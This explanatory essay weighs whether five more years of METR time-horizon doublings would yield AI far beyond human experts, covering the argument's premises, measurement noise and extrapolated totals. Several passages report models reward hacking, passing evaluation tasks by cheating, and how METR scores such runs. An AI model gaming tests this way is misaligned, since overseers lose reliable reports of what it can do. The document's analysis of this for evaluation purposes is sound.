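# Would five more years of compounding AI progress produce systems far beyond the best human experts?

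## The argument and its four premises

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a measured trend. Evaluators test the most capable AI models as they are released and plot the results against release date, and forecasters extrapolate the line. The chart they use most comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's tests, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Five more years would multiply that length by hundreds at the slower rate or by tens of thousands at the faster one. Some researchers and company leaders expect that growth to produce systems far beyond the best human experts, while others accept the chart but reject that forecast.

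The argument for such systems has four premises:

1. The measured ability of frontier models has doubled at a roughly steady interval.
2. It will keep doubling at about that rate for five years.
3. What the tests measure stands for ability at real expert work.
4. A system with that much more of the measured ability would be far beyond the best human experts.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. They are probably not independent, since the money that keeps the trend going depends partly on whether the systems do useful work. The conclusion could still be true if a premise failed, because AI could reach the same level by another route, such as a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

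### The terms in plain words

Growth is linear when a quantity increases by the same amount in each equal period, and exponential when it is multiplied by the same factor, as savings are at a fixed interest rate. The review Inference compares two series that both start at one. The first adds ten at each step and reaches 101 after ten steps, while the second doubles at each step and reaches 1,024.

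The doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. It is roughly 72 divided by the percentage growth per period, a rule of thumb Kucharski gives in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. Savings growing at 6 percent a year therefore double in about twelve years.

A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal multiplications, just as each octave on a piano keyboard takes up the same width and doubles the frequency of the note. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a scale, which is why people in this debate talk about "straight lines on graphs". The slope shows the growth rate, and the gap between two parallel lines is called an offset.

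An S-curve, or sigmoid, grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of total cases in an epidemic. Each patient infects others, so the total multiplies until few people remain to infect. In the early weeks, an S-curve and an exponential are hard to tell apart from the case count alone.

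A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, much as a decathlon combines ten events into one total. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 40 benchmarks, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Progress on the index is measured in points gained per year rather than doublings, so the doublings in premise 1 come mainly from another measure, the time horizon.

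METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. Its success rate varies from task to task. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that a model at its 50 percent horizon completes about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never.

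### Who argues from the trend

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this argument in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He thought it would be very surprising if such consistent improvement suddenly stopped. Extending the trends, he forecast models that work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, a model that matches human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and models that frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

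Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* extrapolated the trend in June 2026. If the trend holds, AI could handle tasks that take a skilled person days during 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027. Anthropic concedes that its exponentials may turn out to be S-curves. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, and it has not yet seen the curve bend. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that forecast, although the time-horizon measurements come from METR.

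The longest extrapolation of the three is in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers non-profit updated in October 2026. It starts from tasks of about three hours at 80 percent reliability and projects month-long tasks in 2028 and multiyear tasks a year or two later. A working month is about 160 hours, a little under six doublings from three hours, and six doublings at four months each take two years. Reaching two working years, some 4,000 hours, takes another four to five doublings. The same page also provides figures for checking Schrittwieser's first forecast. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours at 50 percent reliability, so a full working day was within reach at that standard, but not at 80 percent.

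In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a statement quoted by 80,000 Hours that "if the exponential continues", AI will surpass people at practically everything within a few years at most. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, possibly less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong, or that bottlenecks (steps that have not sped up) could hold back the whole process.

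### Which premise the critics reject

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark has too many compounding errors to support any meaningful conclusion. If he is right, the graph supports neither premise 1 nor premise 3. The criticism matters because the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called the benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

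The top of the chart is also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about twelve times the lower, or more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. This makes it hard to say where any one recent model stands, but it affects the slope across seven years of models much less.

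The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attack premises 2 and 3 in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Marcus calls some of METR's work "terrific" but objects to how people use the result. Their example is a tweet that used such graphs to predict that, within twelve months, AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take longer than an hour. That prediction depends on both the trend continuing and progress on tidy software tasks carrying over to messy ones.

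Premise 3, that the tests represent expert work, has drawn the most criticism lately, some of it based on METR's own results. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

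A weakness of this kind may be a fixed lag or a slower rate of improvement. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR, who writes as joelbkr, assumes that AI is at very different levels in different fields but improves at a similar rate in all of them. If he is right, premise 3 still holds, but with a delay. A field in which the horizon is eight times shorter lags by three doublings, or one year at the four-month rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the rate differs too. He finds that at 80 percent success, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the rate does differ, the gap widens every month and no fixed delay makes up for it. Four or five months of data from one company is thin evidence for a trend, but it comes from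 actual work. Becker also worries that the chart may capture an increasingly narrow part of what people do, because METR's tasks have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train their models.

Premise 4 gets less attention, perhaps because a large enough multiple seems to settle it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog proposed that a system is superhuman once its time horizon is longer than one person could achieve in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours. Reaching that from three hours at 80 percent reliability would take just under fifteen doublings, or almost five years at four months per doubling and more than eight years at seven.

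But a model can have a long horizon on some tasks and still be weak on others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. At 90 percent reliability, it forecasts horizons closer to hours or days. It puts the chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30 percent. On this view, a model could pass the career-length threshold on one kind of task and still be unable to do some of the work of human researchers.

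### Whether a trend without a cause is evidence

A more general objection to premise 2 is that extrapolating a trend doesn't explain it. The physicist David Deutsch argued in a 2009 TED talk that forecasting that a statistical trend will continue, without a hard-to-vary account of what causes it, amounts to saying that a wizard did it. For example, Wiblin calculated in July 2026 that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would match the current output of the entire world economy in early 2028. The world economy grows by a few percent a year, and both trends cannot continue for long. To predict which one will end, a forecaster needs to know what drives them, which the charts don't show.

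The usual reply is that steady trends often predict better than people's explanations for why they must end. joelbkr says that most people who trust straight lines, himself included, were suspicious at first and changed their minds after the lines predicted better than they had. He admits that his post illustrates this view but provides little direct evidence for it. One opponent publicly recanted in 2026 by adding the note "It looks like I was wrong!" to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an attack on straight-line arguments. Alexander adds cases from outside AI. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that additions of solar power would level off, and United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten, but both trends continued. However, he picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often predicted slowdowns do arrive.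 His essay also includes one that did, in the airspeed record.

Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already, for a process that nobody understands. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so he expects about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two. His figure fits a simple formula, in which a trend of age *a* survives another *t* years with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). The formula gives the trend a 7/12, or 58 percent, chance of lasting five more years. Premise 2 also requires progress to continue at the present rate, and the four-month doubling time dates only from 2024. For a trend two and a half years old, the same formula gives a one in three chance of lasting five more years. Neither number deserves much weight, but premise 2 is not a safe assumption even under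 a rule that favours trends.

Many forecasters do have a causal account of AI progress. 80,000 Hours attributes it to larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), longer thinking time and better software that lets models act on their own. Growth in computing power and the research workforce drives all four. This account also shortens the period the forecast can cover, because 80,000 Hours expects these inputs to run into limits around 2028 to 2032. Five years from late 2026 ends within that window.

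A causal argument also doesn't have to extrapolate the trend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates how much computation developers would need to find a learning algorithm as good as the human brain's. He puts the amount between what the field has already used, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper bound based on evolution. He treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely to contain the answer. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the roughly fifteen steps, which gives about a 20 percent chance of finding such an algorithm. Erdil halves this to 10 percent to account for doubts about the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. His estimate covers only human-level AI, not more capable systems.

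Erdil, who is not an AI sceptic, thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that models can already do a little, but that it underestimates progress on tasks they cannot yet do at all. The computer scientist Andrew Ng did not include programming, mathematics or question answering in his 2016 table of what AI could do.

### Three separate claims

People who argue about the trend often conflate the claims that AI progress will continue, that it will continue at the same rate, and that it will end in superhuman ability. Progress can continue while the rate falls. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight, models would still improve every year, but five years would contain seven and a half doublings instead of fifteen, and the final horizon would be about 180 times shorter.

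Progress can also be rapid without producing superhuman ability by a given date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 80,000 Hours describes as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The author expects very impressive systems by early 2027 that perhaps double the speed of research engineering inside AI companies and usually succeed at tasks that take a full working day. He still expects it to be clear by the middle of that year that the prediction was wrong.

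Someone can also doubt that progress will continue at a steady rate and still expect superhuman systems. 80,000 Hours, for example, thinks progress will probably slow after about 2030 unless AI takes over enough of the research, but it still puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 percent.

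## How growth in AI ability is measured

In March 2025, AI models were improving fast on tests but could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. METR therefore proposed the time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can finish.

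### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts by timing people on the tasks it gives AI models. Its early 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Because the contractors are new to each project, a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code might finish it much sooner.

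A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes the next fault.

METR then gives a model software tools and runs it on every task several times, usually six or eight. Each run passes or fails. A model can get a passing score without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking, so reviewers check suspicious runs and correct any scores earned this way.

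The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people a time *t*, METR models the chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

METR models the chance *p* that an AI system completes a task of length *t* as a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. It chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 50 percent horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

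Suppose a model passes 80 percent of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 50 percent on one-hour tasks and 20 percent on four-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For the 15-minute tasks, *t*/*h* is 1/4, and 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. The model's 50 percent horizon is one hour, and its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. If the next record-setting model comes out eight months later with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every four months. For a longer series of models, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date, fits a straight line and calculates the doubling time from its slope.

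Real models have flatter curves than this one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success but only 27 minutes for 80 percent. The first horizon is almost eleven times the second, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, the 90 percent horizon would be about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, which would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects those horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have.

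### The record since GPT-4

METR's headline figure is the 50 percent horizon. The table lists some of the models that raised it.

| Model | Released | Headline horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
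| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
| METR's November 2026 update | – | about a working week (press accounts) | – |

The values down to Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR published in January 2026. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, an extra term in the fit that had made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, so the table's value for Opus 4.5 is slightly too high. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

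Newsroom America reports that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. According to press accounts, the longest horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months. METR also reported a new index, the MCI.

### Which doubling time to use

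People quote doubling times of three to seven months for what looks like one trend because they include different years and use different versions of the task suite. METR's January 2026 analysis compared doubling times on its original suite of 170 tasks with those on the enlarged suite.

| Models released | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
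| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the enlarged suite, so both figures in the top row use the old results for those years. The top row shows the long-run trend, usually described as a seven-month doubling time, and other estimates of it reach about 210 days. The four-month doubling time in most recent commentary is close to the 131-day fit.

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time because it lowered the estimates for some older models and raised them for some newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the enlarged suite better overall, but part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks.

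The choice of which years to fit matters even more. A year of growth multiplies the horizon by 3.6 at a doubling time of 196 days, by 7 at 131 days and by 17 at 89 days. Fits to recent years also depend heavily on the last few models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Five months later, METR's fit to all models since 2024 on the same suite gave 109 days, shorter than either estimate.

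Some evidence suggests that the speed-up is real. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. It could have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These findings are consistent with a speed-up in the kinds of work METR tests, but they give less reason to expect one elsewhere.

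Forecasts are another test. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that in January 2026 the long-run rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for some acceleration, she made a median forecast of 24 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than twice the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. The working week in the November press accounts would be far above her median and at the top of her range, as she had given a 20 percent chance to a horizon of more than about 40 hours.

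The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth means doubling every 110 days, almost exactly the 3.6 months in the November accounts. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but it comes from a line fitted through several years of models, which would bend only gradually if a slowdown had begun.

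A reasonable central estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is about four months. The 89-day figure covers only two years and depends most on the newest models, which METR measures least well.

### Why the newest readings are the weakest

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes enough tasks the model fails. METR's early-2026 suite has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and none that take longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

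The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of four. Many of the longest tasks on the list therefore probably have times that are too high, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. This inflates the 50 percent horizons of the best models.

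METR tried to estimate how far noise in the human task times inflates a model's measured horizon. It added artificial noise to those times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on this number, because the method extrapolates to a noise level that METR cannot observe. A cruder correction, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

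The shape of the curve can also lower a model's 50 percent horizon when its results improve. METR refitted Opus 4.6's results after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the fit. A flatter curve drops below 80 percent at a shorter task length and below 50 percent at a longer one.

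A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every run on two of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed no runs on one and a quarter on the other. Answers to public tasks can leak into training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

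METR must also choose how to score runs in which the model cheats. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored such runs, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose, for example, that a model passes 60 of 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, but cheats in 20 of those passes. Its success rate is 60 percent if METR counts the cheating runs as successes, 50 percent if it drops them and 40 percent if it counts them as failures. With a β of 0.6, the corresponding horizons are about 31, 16 and 8 hours, a range of about two doublings.

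These problems explain the very wide intervals. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and attempts, which accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite but not for noise in the human times. The estimate of a working week reported in November 2026 lies inside the interval METR gave for Opus 4.6 in March. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy the results are. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

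These errors affect the long-run trend less. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent removes about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress if horizons double every four months, while the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is more than seven and a half doublings. Some of the errors also cancel when models are compared, because the models attempt largely the same tasks. METR's corrections mostly lower the newest 50 percent horizons and often raise the 80 percent ones, so the gap between the two is smaller than it looks.

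### Whether twice the horizon means twice the ability

Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not show how much more able a model is when its horizon is twice as long. Under METR's formula with a β of 0.6, a model that succeeds on half of its runs at a given task length will succeed on about 60 percent of them once its horizon doubles. That is a clear improvement, but few people would call it twice the ability.

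The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a different scale. Its statistical model, taken from exam-scoring theory, assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability. The predicted score rises along a logistic curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability. If the two measures track the same underlying skill, adding a fixed number of points to the index should multiply the horizon by a fixed factor.

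According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI finds that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points corresponds to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. Both rates fit the range of METR's recent estimates, but they don't confirm those estimates independently, because the rule comes from METR's data.

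The same progress is therefore a straight line on the index and an exponential in hours. By the five-point rule, a rise of 30 points multiplies the horizon by 64, though it looks modest on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR findings in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, and such a change in slope would show on both scales.

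Forecasters also use the link to estimate horizons that METR's tasks cannot measure. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. That is close to the working week reported in accounts of METR's November update, which supports the conversion a little. But METR had few reliable measurements near that length when people derived the five-point rule, so the estimate assumes the relationship continues beyond the data.

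Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither scale can show how fast ability itself is growing. Saying that AI is improving exponentially, or that it has stalled, requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of ability, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists. Each measure tracks something related to ability and may stretch or compress it, so the exponential trend could come from the choice of scale. His argument applies equally to sceptics' claims that a new model is a small step.

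OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of its coding agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Over the same months, the first rate doubled and the second nearly tripled. Because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, neither can double again once it passes 50 percent, however much the agents improve.

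METR defends the exponential because, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fit the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. Human working time also has a meaning outside the test, unlike an index point, since an employer knows what an eight-hour task is. METR has found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, but calls it a very imperfect proxy for how hard the task is for a model.

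This answers a narrower question than Lewis asks. The fit is good evidence that horizons in hours have grown exponentially, and the data could have turned out otherwise. But it can't show that every extra hour of task length represents the same gain in ability. Going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task may take a different amount of new skill from going from a one-month task to a two-month task.

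Some forecasts don't depend on which scale is used. If a straight line on the logarithmic chart reaches 160 hours in a certain month, the matching line on the index reaches the equivalent score in the same month. The scale does matter for claims about how much ability has grown. METR could in principle check whether the horizon had grown a thousandfold, because the horizon measures task length, but "a thousand times as capable" has no agreed meaning on either scale. By the five-point rule, a thousandfold longer horizon is a gain of about 50 index points.

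## What five years of doublings multiply to

Premise 2 says that measured ability will keep doubling for five years. One formula gives the total:

future value = present value × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

Five years is 60 months, so a four-month doubling time gives 15 doublings, which multiply the starting horizon by 2^15, or 32,768. The table below starts from a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the working week that press accounts give for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that figure for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A work-year here is 2,000 hours.

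| Doubling time | Period or source | Doublings in five years | Growth | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | long-run trend since 2019 | 8.6 | about 380 times | 8 work-years |
| 4 months | models since 2023 | 15 | about 33,000 times | 650 work-years |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 16.7 | about 104,000 times | 2,100 work-years |
| 89 days | models since 2024 | 20.5 | about 1.5 million times | 30,000 work-years |

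The slowest doubling time is 2.4 times as long as the fastest, but after five years the results differ by a factor of almost 4,000. Even at the slowest rate, five years of doublings lead to tasks that would take one expert eight years.

With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows eightfold each year. It would reach two working months after one year, a little over one work-year after two years, ten work-years after three, 82 after four and about 650 after five. Seven-eighths of the final figure would be added in the fifth year, which is the furthest from any data.

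### Errors in the doubling time

If the true doubling time is 4.4 months instead of four, an error of 10 percent, five years contain 13.6 doublings. The horizon then grows about 12,700 times and ends at 255 work-years, 2.6 times lower than with a four-month doubling time. The same 10 percent error lowers the result by a factor of 1.7 for a doubling time of seven months and 3.6 for one of 89 days, because a faster trend has more doublings in five years and the error affects each of them.

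The uncertainty is larger than 10 percent. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) gave an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time. Over five years, the short end gives about 2,700 work-years and the long end about 50. The interval accounts for noise in the fit but not for a change in the trend.

### Offset and slope

An error in the starting value does less damage over time. Suppose the 40-hour figure is 32 times too high for the work a forecaster cares about, so the true horizon is 75 minutes. Since 32 is 2^5, the true horizon is five doublings behind the forecast, and at four months per doubling it reaches each forecast value 20 months late. After five years it is 20 work-years instead of 650, still lower by a factor of 32.

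Naam makes a similar calculation. He estimates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's actual research and 41 times those in Google's, and he points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

The effect of a slower doubling rate grows every year. A horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every seven months falls behind one that doubles every four months by a factor of 2.4 after one year, 14 after three and 86 after five. From late in the fourth year, this gap is larger than the 32-fold offset.

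How fast the time horizon grows on real work may depend on the success rate the forecaster requires. Fitting METR's success curve to OpenAI's published success rates on its own research tasks, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling every 19 months, because the curve became flatter. If these trends held for five years, the 50 percent horizon would grow by a factor of about 4,000 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of nine.

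Each month's curve rests on only two success rates, and the 80 percent figures are well below the range of task lengths in the data. But the calculation suggests why Naam, who uses 80 percent success, finds a slow trend at a company where the 50 percent horizon may have grown almost as fast as METR's.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, two years of 3.5-month doublings leave models' time horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings would have. Even if growth then returns to the old rate, models stay about two years ahead of the old trend. In a middle case for the next five years, horizons double every four months for two more years and then every seven months for three. That would make them about 2,300 times longer, or 45 work-years.

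### What the totals do not mean

Some authors treat these multiples as multiples of ability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extrapolate a seven-month doubling of the 80 percent horizon to 2030 and conclude that AI will then be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

The multiple sounds much less dramatic when converted back into hours. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's first estimate of GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. Two hundred times 25 minutes is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The system "5000 times more capable" than GPT-4 would therefore complete two-week software tasks four times out of five. That would be very useful, but far from what most readers would take the phrase to mean. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 was already 25 times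 as capable as GPT-4. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but the wording would mislead even if it did, because the 5,000-fold growth is in the length of the tasks.

The totals in the table also apply only if success half the time is enough. If METR's success curve keeps the shape it had for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 650 work-years would have an 80 percent horizon of about 65 work-years, a 90 percent horizon of 17 work-years, and a 99 percent horizon of about four working months. Going from 50 to 99 percent reliability would take eleven doublings, or 44 months at four months each. This estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

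Under METR's definition, a horizon of 650 work-years means one coherent piece of work that would take one person 650 working years, not the output of 650 people for a year. Nobody lives long enough to finish such a task, and organisations complete projects that large by dividing them among many people. To test a horizon of centuries, evaluators would have to compare the model with a whole organisation, which is a different measurement from the one that produced the trend.

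### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, and one argument for this comes from how the horizon is defined. METR's 2025 paper on long tasks considers an AI system that can complete every task human experts can, however long, at least half the time. Its 50 percent horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would never fall below half at any task length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR adds that an infinite horizon would not mean unlimited ability, since it covers only tasks that people can do.

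In a simple version of such growth, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. All the doublings together, however many there are, never take more than 40 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length within three years and four months.

If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, five years contain only 9.6 doublings, and the horizon ends at 16 work-years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in early data. The accelerating horizon would complete its first three doublings in just under 11 months and the slowing one in just over 13. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about where the best models stand today.

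METR argues that growth must become faster than exponential if AI comes to match experts at every task. Whether AI will do so is the question at issue, so the argument doesn't show which of these paths AI is on. The case for expecting faster growth soon needs a claim about skills. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports a common view that a model that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months.

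A reader replied to Todd that people don't develop this way. A junior software developer who becomes good at building features that take several weeks does not automatically become as good as a senior developer at guiding a project that takes years. This is a fair objection to the idea that planning skill carries over unchanged to tasks of any length. Each doubling could still be somewhat easier than the last, though, and the 10 percent example shows that a small effect of this kind would be enough.

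The AI Futures Project, which has built forecasts on the horizon, now treats this dispute as a serious weakness of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. They also doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to what they call an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the gain is 0.5, and doubling that gain to 1 makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI.

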